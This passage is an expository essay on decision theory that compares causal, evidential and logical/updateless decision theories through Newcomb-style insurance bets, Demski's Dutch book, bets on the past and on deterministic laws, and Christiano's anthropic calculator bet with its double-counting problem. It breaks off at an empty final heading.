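The transparent box is now empty. The opaque box holds $100 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Before anyone opens it, the agent must also bet on whether the prediction was right. Betting "accurate" wins $25 if it was right and loses $75 if it was wrong. Betting "inaccurate" wins $75 if it was wrong and loses $25 if it was right. In market terms, the agent must either buy or sell 100 shares in "the prediction was right" at $0.75 each.

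| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "accurate" | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet "inaccurate" | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bet "accurate" | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet "inaccurate" | $175 | −$25 |

Suppose the predictor works from a good model of the agent's reasoning and is right with probability r, whichever boxes the agent takes. An LDT agent then values the four rows at

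one box, "accurate": 125r − 75(1 − r) = 200r − 75
one box, "inaccurate": 75
both boxes, "accurate": 25
both boxes, "inaccurate": 175(1 − r) − 25r = 175 − 200r.

The first row is worth more than $75 when the predictor is right more than 75% of the time (200r > 150). It is then also worth more than the fourth row, which it overtakes at 62.5%. The 75% threshold equals the share price. Once she has decided to take one box, buying the 100 shares adds 100 × (r − 0.75), the usual p − c for each share. The calculation is the same under EDT. With a 90% predictor, the rows average $105, $75, $25 and −$5.

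Nine times out of ten, agents who follow the first row end up in the left column and get $125, while agents who follow the fourth end up in the right column and lose $25. Her choice of the first row can still look like a waste of money, because the fourth row pays $50 more in both columns: $175 against $125 on the left, and −$25 against −$75 on the right.

Taking the bet is also not a sure loss compared with declining it, even by the causalist's own accounting. Suppose she could take one box and skip the bet. If the predictor expected one box, she would have $100, and the bet would raise this to $125. If the predictor expected both, she would have nothing, and the bet would lose her $75. At 90% accuracy, the bet adds $15 on average.

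### Ordering with the choice or after it

CDT's recommendation depends on when the agent places his order. Suppose he chooses his boxes and his bet in a single act, and let q be his probability that the predictor expected one box. Nothing he does now affects q, so the four rows have expected values of 200q − 75, 75, 25 and 200q − 25 dollars. Whatever q is, each row with "accurate" is $50 worse than one of the rows with "inaccurate". He therefore bets "inaccurate", taking both boxes if q is above one half and one box if it is below.

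A counterparty can make money from this even if the bet is optional. Without the bet, either choice of boxes is worth 100q to the trader. Betting "inaccurate" adds 75 − 100q if he takes one box and 100q − 25 if he takes both. These two amounts sum to $50, so he always expects to gain at least $25 from one of the options. The counterparty makes 100r − 75 on average, or $15 with a 90% predictor. This is a version of Oesterheld and Conitzer's Adversarial Offer, with a share price in place of the seller's boxes.

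Suppose instead that he must choose his boxes before he bets. When he places the order, he treats his choice as evidence about the prediction. He is 90% sure that the prediction was right, so he switches sides in the market, buys "accurate" at $0.75 and earns the $15 himself. When he chooses his boxes, he knows that he will make this bet, so one-boxing is worth 200q − 75 and two-boxing is worth $25. One-boxing is better if q is above one half. A CDT agent should therefore make whichever choice he expects to make. Either way, he ends up in a row that pays $50 less, in both columns, than another row.

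The LDT agent places the same orders while she chooses and after she has chosen, because she gives the prediction the same probability of being right at both times.

Ahmed uses the sequential version against a common defence of two-boxing, the principle that nobody should take an option knowing that some identifiable alternative would have left them better off. According to Weirich's (2015) review of the book, Ahmed holds that anyone who accepts this principle for single choices must also accept it for sequences of choices, where CDT violates it.

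Wolfgang Schwarz rejects that step in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*. He finds the principle plausible for a single choice because an agent should make the most of what he controls. But at the first stage the agent controls only which boxes he takes, so he should treat his later bet like another person's act. Similarly, two players who both defect in a prisoner's dilemma know that another pair of choices would have been better for both, but neither can bring it about. Schwarz also denies that the agent has anything to regret. Had he taken both boxes, he would still have bet "accurate" afterwards and made $25 instead of $125. Weirich gives a similar defence, distinguishing the options an agent controls directly from the sequences he controls only indirectly.

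This is a good answer to the charge of inconsistency, and a CDT agent need not lose money in Newcomb Insurance. Schwarz favours a form of CDT that picks the best of the choices an agent could stably settle on. An agent who follows it takes one box and bets "accurate", as an LDT agent does. Being able to fix both stages at once can even leave such an agent poorer. *More on dynamic consistency in CDT* adds the option of letting a fair coin choose the boxes, with a predictor who foresees everything except how the coin lands. An agent who could fix both stages at once would toss the coin and bet "inaccurate", for an average of $75. An agent who decides one stage at a time takes one box, bets "accurate" and collects $125. An agent who could combine taking both boxes with a bet against the predictor could not stably intend to take one box, and the predictor would know it.

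The appeal to control does not always protect the agent's money, though. A commenter on the same post describes three boxes arranged in a cycle. The agent takes one and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next. The predictor foresees which box he will end up with and leaves it empty, puts $100 in the box after it, and puts a bill charging him $100 in the box before it. Let x be his probability of keeping his first box. Keeping it is worth 100x − 100 to a CDT agent and swapping is worth 100x − 60, so swapping looks $40 better whatever x is. He therefore pays $60 and gets an empty box, though his first box would also have been empty if he had kept it. Schwarz accepts that CDT requires the swap if the predictor can foresee how the agent's indecision will end, and calls the case worrying. An LDT agent expects whichever box she ends up with to be empty, so she does not pay to swap.

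Side bets can produce a sure loss too. In Psycho-Insurance, another of Ahmed's cases, pressing a button costs $1 if a predictor expected the agent to press it and pays $1 if she didn't. Her predictions are right at least 75% of the time. The agent may then bet $1.50 to win $0.50 that the prediction was right. An agent who presses and then bets loses $0.50 either way. If the prediction was right, the agent loses $1 on the button and wins $0.50 on the bet, and if it was wrong, the agent wins $1 on the button and loses $1.50 on the bet.

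A CDT agent who considers one step at a time can do this. He starts out thinking that he probably won't press, infers that she predicted the same, and presses. He then concludes that she probably predicted he would press, and takes the bet. If he had started out unsure and looked ahead, he would not have pressed, as Weirich describes. An LDT agent doesn't press, because pressing loses money on average against such a predictor, and then takes the bet whenever the accuracy is above 75%. Ahmed argues in *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective* that such losses arise because CDT ignores what an act is evidence of while the agent is choosing it, but lets him use that evidence in his next decision.

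### Demski's Dutch book

Abram Demski has tried to turn that mismatch into a general method for taking an agent's money. *Dutch-Booking CDT* presented the first version, which Demski replaced with a more careful one in 2020. For any act a, let edt(a) be the average payoff given that the agent does a, and let cdt(a) be the average payoff supposing that it does a, however the agent works out such suppositions. If edt(a) and cdt(a) differ, a bookie makes two trades with the agent.

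Take the case where cdt(a) is the higher number. Shortly before the decision, the bookie offers a certificate that pays cdt(a) minus whatever a actually yields, and is void if the agent does something else. At this point his own act is just another uncertain event to the agent, so he values the certificate at

P(a) × (cdt(a) − edt(a)).

This is positive, and the bookie charges less than that, say 2d. Then, as part of the decision, the bookie offers to buy the certificate back for d. The agent now values everything by his suppositions. If he is considering a, he expects the certificate to pay cdt(a) − cdt(a) = 0, and if he is considering any other act, the certificate is void. Since it is worth nothing to him either way, he sells it back whichever act he chooses, and he loses d overall. When cdt(a) is the lower number, the bookie reverses the certificate and does the same.

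Suppose a predictor with 90% accuracy has put $10 in whichever of two boxes she expected a trader not to pick. He thinks he is equally likely to pick either box. If he picks the left box, he will find $1 on average, but under CDT picking it is worth $5, since he thinks the money is equally likely to be in either. The certificate therefore pays $5 minus the contents of the left box if he picks that box. Before he picks, the certificate is worth 0.5 × ($5 − $1) = $2 to him, and he buys it for $1. While he picks, he thinks it is worth nothing and sells it for $0.50. He loses $0.50 on the two trades, whichever box he picks and whatever is inside.

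The bookie can do this knowing only the trader's own probabilities, and the trader receives no news between the two trades. A trader who looks ahead might still avoid the loss by refusing to buy something he knows he will sell for less. The bookie can prevent this by making the second offer unconditional, paying $0.50 to anyone who takes on the certificate's obligations, whether or not he owns a certificate. The trader knows he will accept this offer later whether or not he buys the certificate, so the certificate is still worth an extra $2 to him now. Demski's original version used an unconditional second offer for the same reason.

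The argument works only if the agent gives act a some positive probability just before he decides. If he is certain that he won't do a, the certificate is worth nothing to him and edt(a) is undefined. A CDT agent who is sure he will take both of Newcomb's boxes can therefore disagree with EDT about one-boxing without losing money. The amount the bookie can take is also proportional to P(a). Demski thinks that real reasoners seldom know their own choices for certain, which seems right. But the source of the uncertainty matters. If the trader always means to go right and his hand occasionally slips to the left, he sells the certificate back only when he acts as intended. After a slip he still holds it, and it pays, so the two trades no longer guarantee a loss.

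A second assumption is that the bookie can attach bets to acts without disturbing anything else. A commenter called Diffractor objects that attaching a bet creates a new decision problem. In Diffractor's example, the left path is worth 0, the right path is worth −10, and a cosmic-ray strike subtracts another 1,000. The agent would go right only if a ray had scrambled it, so going right is worth −10 by supposition and −1,010 by conditional probability. A bookie might then charge 1 unit for a bet that pays 12 if the agent goes right unharmed. With the bet, going right is worth +1, which is better than going left, so it no longer indicates a cosmic-ray strike, and the gap the bookie wanted to exploit disappears.

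Demski answers by making the bets too small to change which act is best. In the worked reply, the agent still faces a sure loss, but of only nine tenths of a millionth of a unit. The revised certificate also helps, because at the moment of choice the agent thinks it worthless whichever act he is considering, so it shouldn't affect which one he chooses. The argument does assume that buying the certificate doesn't change what the agent will do. Ordinary Dutch books, such as the one with the two rain shares, also assume that placing a bet doesn't affect the event, so a critic who rejects the assumption here has to explain why it fails for bets about acts.

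### Does the argument reach LDT?

In Demski's argument, "CDT" means any method of working out what would happen if the agent acted otherwise, so the argument also applies to logical counterfactuals. An LDT agent is safe from the bookie when her logical counterfactuals agree with her conditional probabilities, as they do in Newcomb's problem with a predictor who models her. She gives the prediction a 90% chance of being right using either one, so the bookie has no difference to exploit.

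FDT's estimates differ from conditional probabilities when a background trait makes people both lucky and eager to buy a share. Suppose a trader thinks the share has a 60% chance of paying on the supposition that her procedure outputs "buy", and an 80% chance given that she buys. If she is equally likely to buy or not, a certificate that pays the share's payout minus $0.60 whenever she buys is worth 0.5 × $0.20 = $0.10 to her beforehand, and nothing while she is deciding. A bookie could first sell it to her for $0.06, then buy it back for $0.03 while she is deciding. She can protect herself by noticing how eager she is before she deals with the bookie, because once she knows that, buying the share tells her nothing more about the trait.

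The opposite gap can arise when a predictor knows less about the agent's choice than the agent does. What she knows then makes the prediction irrelevant as evidence, so conditional probability gives her no reason to leave the second box. Demski concludes that an agent using timeless decision theory must either take both boxes in such a case or be open to the Dutch book.

An updateless agent who chooses a whole policy can at least avoid the sure loss. Buying the certificate and selling it back for less leaves her d poorer than doing neither in every outcome, so she never picks that policy. But if the bookie offers the second trade by itself, she may accept it. She thinks she is receiving d for an obligation that costs nothing on average, while an onlooker who trusts the conditional probabilities expects her to pay out more than she received. An LDT agent is fully protected only if her counterfactuals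 match her conditional probabilities for every act she might take, and nobody can show that they do in general while the counterfactuals lack a definition.

### Betting on the past

Ahmed's bets on the past and on the laws of nature are harder for LDT to handle, because nobody in them has modelled the agent. In Betting on the Past, the agent is sure that the past and the laws of nature together determine everything he does. He must raise his arm or keep it down, and each act is a bet on the proposition P that yesterday's state of the universe, combined with the laws, guarantees that his arm stays down. Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* gives the payoffs as follows.

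| | P true | P false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise arm | $10 | −$1 |
| Keep arm down | $1 | −$10 |

He can't affect yesterday's state or the laws of nature, and raising his arm pays $9 more whether P is true or false, so a CDT agent raises it. But P is true exactly when his arm stays down, so he always loses $1 by raising it and wins $1 by keeping it down. An EDT agent keeps it down. Even if the first bet were voluntary, and he could keep his arm down without winning or losing anything, a CDT agent would accept it if he thought P had more than a 1 in 11 chance of being true.

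Schwarz points out in *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)* that a bookie who wants to know whether P was true would presumably look at the agent's arm. The payout then depends on the arm, which the agent controls, so CDT agrees with EDT that he should keep it down. Similarly, if P means only that the past causes him to keep his arm down, he can arguably make P false by raising it. CDT and EDT disagree only if P is purely about the physical state of the distant past and the bet is settled by looking at that state. In that case Schwarz is inclined to raise the arm, since the bet then looks like Newcomb's problem. No exchange could list such a contract, so the case tests what a theory recommends but puts no one's money at risk.

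### Betting on the laws

In the companion case, the agent has good evidence for some deterministic theory D and wins a prize for saying correctly whether D is true. Betting on D seems obviously right, but on the usual account of counterfactuals, CDT gives him no reason to prefer it to betting against D. On that account, if a person had acted differently, the past would have been the same up to about the moment of action, and a small violation of the actual laws would have allowed the different act. Suppose D is true and the agent bets on it. If he had bet against it, the past would have been the same and D would have been false, so he would have won that bet too, and betting against D therefore never looks worse.

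The difficulty goes deeper than one account of counterfactuals. As Schwarz puts it in *Decision-making under determinism*, the distant past and deterministic laws together settle what the agent does, so he can't hold both fixed and vary his choice. Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, turns this into a proof about every theory that values an act by its average payoff on the supposition that the agent performs it. Let H say that the state of the world at the start of 1900, together with D, entails that the agent raises his hand. In one problem he raises his hand to bet on D and keeps it down to bet against D. In the other, he receives a large prize if H is true and a small bonus for keeping his hand down, which is Newcomb's problem with history as the predictor. Write P-up and P-down for the probabilities the theory uses when it supposes each act. Then:

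betting on D requires P-up(D) > P-down(not D)
always taking the bonus requires P-up(H) ≤ P-down(H).

If the hand goes up and D is true, H must be true, so P-up(D) ≤ P-up(H). If the hand stays down and H is true, D must be false, so P-down(H) ≤ P-down(not D). Together with the second requirement, these inequalities give P-up(D) ≤ P-down(not D), which contradicts the first requirement, so no theory of this kind can both bet on well-supported laws and always take the bonus.

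Several causalists respond by changing how CDT evaluates counterfactuals. Cian Dorr keeps the laws fixed and lets the past vary, which gives Ahmed's preferred answer in both bets. Schwarz objects that this abandons part of CDT's motivation, because an agent who keeps his arm down does not bring about anything good by doing so. Kment shows that the proposal fails for a slightly different bet, on whether the laws, whatever they are, lead from yesterday's actual state to a lowered arm. Holding the laws fixed also fixes whether that proposition is true, so the agent again takes the losing side. Williamson and Sandgren (2021), in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, instead add impossible worlds to the account of counterfactuals, or reword the decision so that it refers rigidly to the relevant facts. Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, proposes an account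 on which neither the past nor the laws would have been different.

James Joyce replies that if D is true, the agent is hardly facing a decision, because one of his two options is impossible, though he doesn't know which. He can therefore choose as if D were false. Schwarz leans towards saying that there is no fact about what the agent should do in either bet. On either reply, CDT doesn't give a wrong answer in principle, but an agent who is offered a prize still has to either move his arm or not.

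Fusco, in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, accepts Elga's proof but denies that it shows CDT to be at fault. The proof uses the same probabilities in both problems. Fusco argues that the prizes can change how likely the agent thinks he is to raise his hand, and with it what he thinks the laws predict, so his probabilities needn't be the same in both problems by the time he acts. If he faces both bets at once, he has a third problem. Suppose he can collect $1,000 for keeping his hand down, and a stranger offers a further prize for betting correctly on D. With a $100 prize he still keeps his hand down, but with a $2,000 prize raising it becomes a stable choice, and he almost certainly wins the $2,000.

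Kment proposes a hybrid of EDT and CDT. The agent evaluates his options using EDT if he assumes that facts beyond his influence settle what he will do, and using CDT if he assumes that they don't. He then averages the two evaluations, weighting each by how likely he thinks its assumption is. An agent who does this wins the dollar in Betting on the Past but still agrees with ordinary CDT about some versions of Newcomb's problem.

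LDT can't avoid Elga's result either if it uses the same rule for supposing an output in both problems, and its usual argument about copies gives little guidance on which verdict to drop. Carlsmith's *Can you control the past?* argues for "controlling" distant and past events using two perfect software twins who receive the same inputs. But yesterday's universe contained no twin of Ahmed's agent. If a predictor had used the laws to calculate forward from yesterday's state, the calculation would have included a run of the agent's decision procedure, and an LDT agent would keep her arm down for the same reason that she takes one box.

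Without the predictor, an LDT agent could describe P in two ways. She could treat "what yesterday's state leads to under the laws" as a calculation that includes her own decision procedure. If the procedure outputs "keep it down", so does the calculation, which makes P true and wins her $1. Or she could treat P as the claim that yesterday's physical state was one of a long list of states. Her output then has no bearing on P, and she raises her arm and loses $1, as a CDT agent would. FDT takes its graph as given, so it doesn't settle which description is right. Choosing a policy from the prior instead of conditioning first doesn't help, because the agent sees no evidence between forming her prior and acting. An EDT agent wins the dollar without having to choose between the descriptions.

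## Bets shared with copies who saw the same evidence

The reasoning that protects an LDT trader from the Adversarial Offer can lead her to make bad bets when she applies it to other people who think as she does. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, describes one such bet, on which an EDT agent loses money on average. Nobody has to predict the agent, and the bookie doesn't need to know anything the agent doesn't.

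### The calculator bet

The bet is on a mathematical statement X, such as "some square number leaves a remainder of 139926 when divided by 314159". The trader can't work this out in her head and gives it a 50% probability. She then checks it on a calculator, which shows "true", but a random fault reverses the calculator's answer 1% of the time. A bookie offers her a bet that wins $1 if X is true and loses $1,000 if it is false, which is equivalent to buying 1,001 shares in X at about $0.999 each.

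She is now 99% sure of X, so her own bet is worth

0.99 × $1 − 0.01 × $1,000 = −$9.01.

A CDT trader refuses it. An EDT trader takes it if four assumptions hold:

1. She has impartial values. She cares about the total that she and her copies win, whoever wins it.
2. The universe is so large that many copies of her face this same decision, each with a separate calculator. (Christiano finds this plausible, mainly because one popular interpretation of quantum mechanics implies it.)
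3. She handles uncertainty about mathematics in the same way as uncertainty about ordinary facts.
4. She updates her beliefs on what she has seen before she applies EDT.

Let N be the number of copies. If X is true, 0.99N of them see "true", and if it is false, 0.01N do. All the copies who see "true" have the same evidence and reason in the same way, so they all do what she does. If she bets, their combined result is

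X true: 0.99N × $1 = $0.99N
X false: 0.01N × −$1,000 = −$10N.

She gives the first case a probability of 99%, so the bet is worth

0.99 × $0.99N − 0.01 × $10N = $0.88N,

or $0.88 per copy, and she accepts. But before anyone looked at a calculator, the policy "bet if the display shows true" was worth

0.5 × $0.99N − 0.5 × $10N = −$4.505N,

a loss of about $4.50 per copy. On average only half the copies see "true" and bet, so each bet loses $9.01, just as the CDT trader calculated.

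This loss is expected rather than certain, because every bettor wins if X is true. The bookie earns an average of $9.01 from even a single customer. She also expects to lose $9.01 on her own bet, but she makes it because she thinks the group as a whole will come out ahead.

### Where the extra confidence comes from

Suppose the bet wins w dollars if X is true and loses l dollars if it is false. She accepts if

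0.99 × 0.99N × w > 0.01 × 0.01N × l,

which means that l/w is below 99², or 9,801. She will risk up to $9,801 to win $1, as if she were 99.99% sure of X, although the calculator justifies risking only $99. On each side of the inequality, the first number is her belief about X and the second is the fraction of copies who bet. Both numbers come from the calculator's reliability, so she counts its reading twice.

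Suppose 100 copies face 200 such questions, and X is true in half of them. On each of the 100 true questions, 99 copies bet and win $99 between them. On each of the 100 false ones, one copy bets and loses $1,000. The group loses $90,100 in all, yet 9,900 of the 10,000 bets were on questions where the group made money. A bettor who asks how her group is likely to do on her question is averaging over bettors, so she counts each winning question 99 times and each losing question once. She gets an average gain of $88 per question, when the true average is a loss of about $450.

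Less reliable calculators can do more damage. With reliability r, she bets at odds of up to (r/(1 − r))² to 1. For a share that pays $1 if X is true, this gives:

| Calculator's reliability | What the share is worth | Most she will pay | Average loss at that price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $0.60 | $0.69 | $0.09 |
| 75% | $0.75 | $0.90 | $0.15 |
| 90% | $0.90 | $0.988 | $0.088 |
| 99% | $0.99 | $0.9999 | $0.0099 |

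The error arises only if the number of bettors depends on whether X is true. If all the copies read the same display, or if a design flaw makes all their calculators fail together, either every copy sees "true" or none does. The number of bettors is then N whether X is true or false, so the bet is worth −$9.01N and she refuses it.

### Counting once, in either place

The calculator's reading can affect her decision through her belief about X or through the number of copies who bet. She gets the odds right if the reading affects her decision in exactly one of these ways. The table shows the highest odds she would accept.

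| | Counts only her own bet | Counts every copy's bet |
|---|---|---|
| Believes X at 99% | 99 to 1 | 9,801 to 1 |
| Keeps her prior of 50% | 1 to 1 | 99 to 1 |

Philosophers know this pattern from the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday if it lands heads, and on both Monday and Tuesday if it lands tails, and she never remembers an earlier waking. "Thirders" hold that on waking she should give heads a probability of 1/3, because only one of the three possible wakings follows heads. "Halfers" hold that it stays at 1/2. Suppose that at each waking she can buy a share that pays $1 if the coin landed tails. She will buy two shares after tails and one after heads, so on Sunday she can calculate that always buying breaks even on average at a price of about $0.67. A thirder who counts only the present purchase will pay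 up to $0.67. So will a halfer who treats her choice as evidence of what she does at the other waking, and therefore counts both purchases. But a thirder who counts both purchases will pay up to $0.80, and at that price she loses an average of $0.20 per experiment.

Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory*, notes that an evidential reasoner who uses one of the two standard rules for such beliefs generally makes the same decisions as a causal reasoner who uses the other, so neither her beliefs nor her decision theory can be inferred from her bets alone. Cooper and colleagues build on the causal combination, starting from an earlier result that CDT is compatible with the best policy chosen in advance if the agent weights each possible world by the number of copies in it and all the dependence runs through exact copies.

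*A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer, 2015) explains why the evidential combination is less dependable. To a causal thirder, the evidential halfer makes two mistakes that can cancel. She leaves the number of wakings out of her beliefs, then puts it into her payoffs. The mistakes cancel exactly only if she can't tell her own situation apart from the others in which she would choose the same way. Suppose she wakes in a white room and would choose the same way in a black one. She counts the black-room bets in her payoffs, but seeing white has already ruled out the worlds in which only a black-room bet took place. Conitzer uses this mismatch to construct a Dutch book against her.

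*Lukas Finnveden's Shortform* gives an example in which mathematical proofs produce the same gap. Take two unrelated statements, each with a 50% chance of being true, and let X be the claim that both are true. A trader proves the first statement while her copy tries to prove the second, and neither has time for more. She now gives X a probability of 50%. If X is true, her copy has also found a proof, and both of them will bet on X and win. If X is false, her copy has found nothing, so only the trader bets, and she loses. The stakes therefore look twice as high to her when X is true, and she will risk $2 to win $1. Before either of them looked for a proof, there were four equally likely cases: one with two winning bets, two with one losing bet each, and one with no bets. Across these cases two bets win and two lose, so she should have accepted no worse than even odds. At two to one, the pair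 loses $0.50 on average.

### Which theories make the mistake

Any agent, whether or not she uses EDT, makes the same mistake if she updates on her evidence and then counts the effects of her choice on every copy. She can calculate those effects from conditional probabilities or from logical counterfactuals. If she supposes that her decision procedure outputs "bet" on reading "true", she must suppose that all the copies with that reading bet, and the sum again comes to $0.88N. Among the LDT variants, timeless decision theory is vulnerable because it updates first, but updateless decision theory and FDT, as Yudkowsky and Soares write its formula, are not.

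Yudkowsky noticed the inconsistency in an early example, which readers take apart in the discussion thread *Actually... how is this an anthropic situation AT ALL?*. An unknown binary digit of pi determines whether 18 of an agent's 20 copies wake in green rooms and 2 in red rooms, or the reverse. Someone asks every copy in a green room whether to pay $1 to each green-room copy and take $3 from each red-room copy, and does it only if they all agree. A copy who wakes in a green room is 90% sure that most of the rooms are green, so agreeing is worth

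0.9 × (18 × $1 − 2 × $3) + 0.1 × (2 × $1 − 18 × $3) = $5.60.

Before anyone woke up, the same policy had an expected value of −$20. Yudkowsky observes that timeless agents answer as if they controlled all their copies. He concludes that agents who update in this way would rewrite themselves to stop doing so if they could.

The conflict also arises when the agent doesn't care about its copies and wants only to maximise the number of paperclips. If all the green-room copies agree, they create one paperclip when most rooms are green and destroy three when most are red. Agreeing is worth 0.9 − 0.3 = +0.6 paperclips after waking, but 0.5 − 1.5 = −1 beforehand. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested to Yudkowsky that each copy should claim only its share of the responsibility, 1/18 of the gain or 1/2 of the loss. Agreeing is then worth 0.9 × 1/18 − 0.1 × 3/2 = −0.1, so the copies refuse. The same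 rule works for the calculator bet, where dividing the total by the number of bettors gives −$9.01 again. The rule is odd for someone who cares about the total and thinks her choice determines all of it, and Yudkowsky's first reaction was distaste.

A reader called Psy-Kosh devised a version of the example without copies. Twenty people who reason alike agree on a strategy, then each draws a marble from a bucket that holds either 18 green and 2 red marbles or the reverse. Everyone with a green marble has to answer the question, and the arithmetic is the same as before. The calculator bet doesn't need a vast universe either. A firm could employ 100 traders with the same training, give each a separate calculator, and pay them all according to its total profit. If each trader updates first and then assumes that colleagues with the same reading will act alike, they will pay $0.999 for shares worth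 $0.99.

### Choosing the policy first

An agent who chooses a policy from her prior avoids the mistake. She asks what she and her copies would earn, on average, if everyone who saw "true" took the bet. The answer is −$4.50 per copy, so she refuses. She still makes use of the calculator, because its reliability determines how many copies bet when X is true and how many when it is false. If she could lose only $50 instead of $1,000, the policy of betting would be worth

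0.5 × $0.99N − 0.5 × 0.01N × $50 = $0.245N,

and she would accept. In general she accepts odds of up to 99 to 1, like any trader who is 99% confident. In counterfactual mugging, the updateless agent is the one whose behaviour looks strange. Here it is the agent who updates first.

Christiano concludes that EDT agents more or less have to be updateless. He suggests that, for these agents, updating describes part of the calculation of expected payoffs rather than a change to make to their beliefs beforehand. If a "belief" means the odds at which someone will bet, then the decision theory produces beliefs instead of taking them as inputs.

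Finnveden accepts much of this but doubts that a real reasoner can do it. Nobody has a complete prior. He can produce a probability for almost anything when asked, but all his answers together would contradict each other, and he would have to reason to make them consistent. The example of the two statements suggests that learning from proofs brings back the double counting. Someone replied that all the correlated agents must share the beliefs an agent needs to get started, so those beliefs can't resemble a proof that one agent has and another lacks. Finnveden is not convinced that correlated agents would all start from the same beliefs.

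He was sympathetic to EDT but says the problem has made him less happy with it. He calls the double count an avoidable accounting error in mundane situations, and thinks it can leave an EDT agent worse off than a CDT agent. A CDT trader declines the calculator bet and keeps her money. This is a more serious criticism of EDT than saying that it forgoes a gain, as agents who update do in counterfactual mugging.

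### Is it a mistake at all?

Some readers of Christiano's argument think the trader should take the bet. They argue that the number of copies who bet with her is a real effect of her choice, so she should count it. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (DiGiovanni, 2024) develops this position. DiGiovanni holds that a decision should take into account both how likely each possible world is and what the choice settles within each world, and sees no reason to drop one of these just because both depend on the same evidence.

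DiGiovanni defends such an agent against the charge that she loses money. If she can commit to a policy before she looks at the calculator, she sees that betting loses $4.50 per copy and commits to refuse. If she can't, she never decides from that earlier point of view, and DiGiovanni denies that she should be bound by what she would have chosen from it. On this view, once she has evidence about which world is actual, the alternatives that had equal weight in her prior don't exist.

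That account of rationality may be coherent, but it doesn't stop the trader from losing money. A bookie can wait to make his offer until she has read the display, and his average profit is $9.01 whether or not she ever held the earlier point of view. She loses money on average over many runs, though DiGiovanni would answer that she isn't trying to do well on that average.

DiGiovanni also objects to an agent changing her beliefs to suit her decision theory. The double count causes no losses for a CDT agent or a selfish one, and it would be strange if how likely X is depended on whether she is selfish. This is a good reason to leave her credence at 99%. But it isn't an objection to choosing a policy from the prior, because DiGiovanni notes that an EDT agent who does so makes the same choices whatever rule she uses to form beliefs about her own position.

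Simply refusing to update can also go wrong, as another of DiGiovanni's cases shows. Ten people stand in a room with their eyes closed. God picks one of them at random and tosses a fair coin, then puts a red jacket on that person if it lands heads, and on all ten if it lands tails. Everyone in a red jacket may take a bet that wins, say, $5 on heads and loses $1 on tails. One of them finds she has a red jacket. She cares only about her own money, and she doesn't update, because someone was always going to get a jacket. The bet then looks worth 0.5 × $5 − 0.5 × $1 = $2. But for a person who doesn't yet know whether she will get a jacket, the policy of taking the bet is worth

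0.5 × 0.1 × $5 − 0.5 × $1 = −$0.25.

She has counted the evidence in neither place, like the agent in the "1 to 1" cell of the table above. If she had updated, she would have given heads a probability of 1/11 and refused the bet. Choosing a policy from the prior also gives the right answer here, if the prior includes her uncertainty about which of the ten people she is.

### Whose bets the trader counts

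Other critics accept the update but argue that the trader left out some of the relevant copies. She counted only those who saw "true", but the copies who saw "false" are in a position just like hers. Suppose the bookies offer them the mirror-image bet, which wins $1 if X is false and loses $1,000 if it is true. If she bets on what her calculator shows, they will bet on what theirs show. Then 0.99N copies win $1 and 0.01N copies lose $1,000 whether X is true or false, for a total of −$9.01N. Her belief about X no longer affects the total, and she again accepts odds of up to 99 to 1.

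This repair works only if the copies who saw "false" also have a bet to make. If the bookies deal only with people whose displays show "true", the other copies win and lose nothing, so including them leaves her at 9,801 to 1.

A participant in the discussion with Finnveden therefore proposes a much wider group: everyone like her, anywhere, who bets on a question they know little about. She has seen no readings for those other questions, so she can judge her policy there only from the prior, and there it loses $4.50 per copy. A single other question of the same kind, with the same number of copies, is enough to make her refuse the original bet. The effect on the odds she will accept is gradual:

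| Other questions she counts | Highest odds she accepts |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9,801 to 1 |
| 1 | 289 to 1 |
| 10 | 118 to 1 |
| 100 | 101 to 1 |

The odds approach 99 to 1 but never reach it, because her own question always raises them slightly. Finnveden concedes that the proposal may give the right answers in practice but finds it unsatisfying because it relies on each bet being a small part of a large universe. If she learned that one decision was important and widespread enough to outweigh the rest, EDT might still tell her to double count for that decision.

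Whether a trader takes the bet also depends on what she wants. A selfish trader refuses because her own bet has an expected value of −$9.01. A trader who cares about the average winnings of those who bet also refuses, because she gives that average a 99% chance of being $1 and a 1% chance of being −$1,000. Only a trader who cares about the total winnings is vulnerable, though she doesn't need to care much about her copies' winnings if she has many copies. With a million of them, she would take the bet even if she valued each copy's dollar at a hundredth of a cent. Most people who use prediction markets don't consider the winnings of distant copies, so the bet doesn't threaten them, but traders who share a firm's profits have more reason to worry.

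### Winning a lottery by making copies

In another of Finnveden's examples, the agent chooses how many copies there will be. She cares only about how much money reaches a certain charity, and she can pay $10 for a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning $100. Buying the ticket gives the charity $1 on average, compared with $10 if she donates the money directly.

But she can also cheaply make up to 1,000 copies of herself, in whatever state of mind she likes. She considers a plan to buy the ticket and, if it wins, to create 1,000 copies who have exactly the evidence she has now. Suppose she weights each possible world by how many people in it have her evidence, as thirders do. If she follows the plan, there are 1,001 such people in a winning world and one in a losing world. Given that she follows it, the probability that the ticket wins is therefore

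(0.01 × 1,001) / (0.01 × 1,001 + 0.99 × 1) = 10.01/11 = 91%.

Under EDT, the plan is worth 0.91 × $100 = $91, so she should buy the ticket. The copies make the plan look like good news but don't increase what the charity receives, and she gives up $9 on average by following the plan.

One reply to Finnveden distinguishes this case from the calculator bet, attributing the mistake here to EDT's general rule of choosing whichever act would be the best news. It suggests that timeless decision theory and FDT would refuse the ticket. That seems right, since which ticket wins doesn't depend on anyone's decision procedure, and an LDT agent who supposes a different output should leave the chance of winning at 1%. So an LDT agent who updates first would make the mistake with the calculator but not with the lottery. An agent who chooses her policy from the prior, whether she is evidential or logical,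 avoids both mistakes, because before the draw the plan is worth $1.

### Learning the mistake from experience

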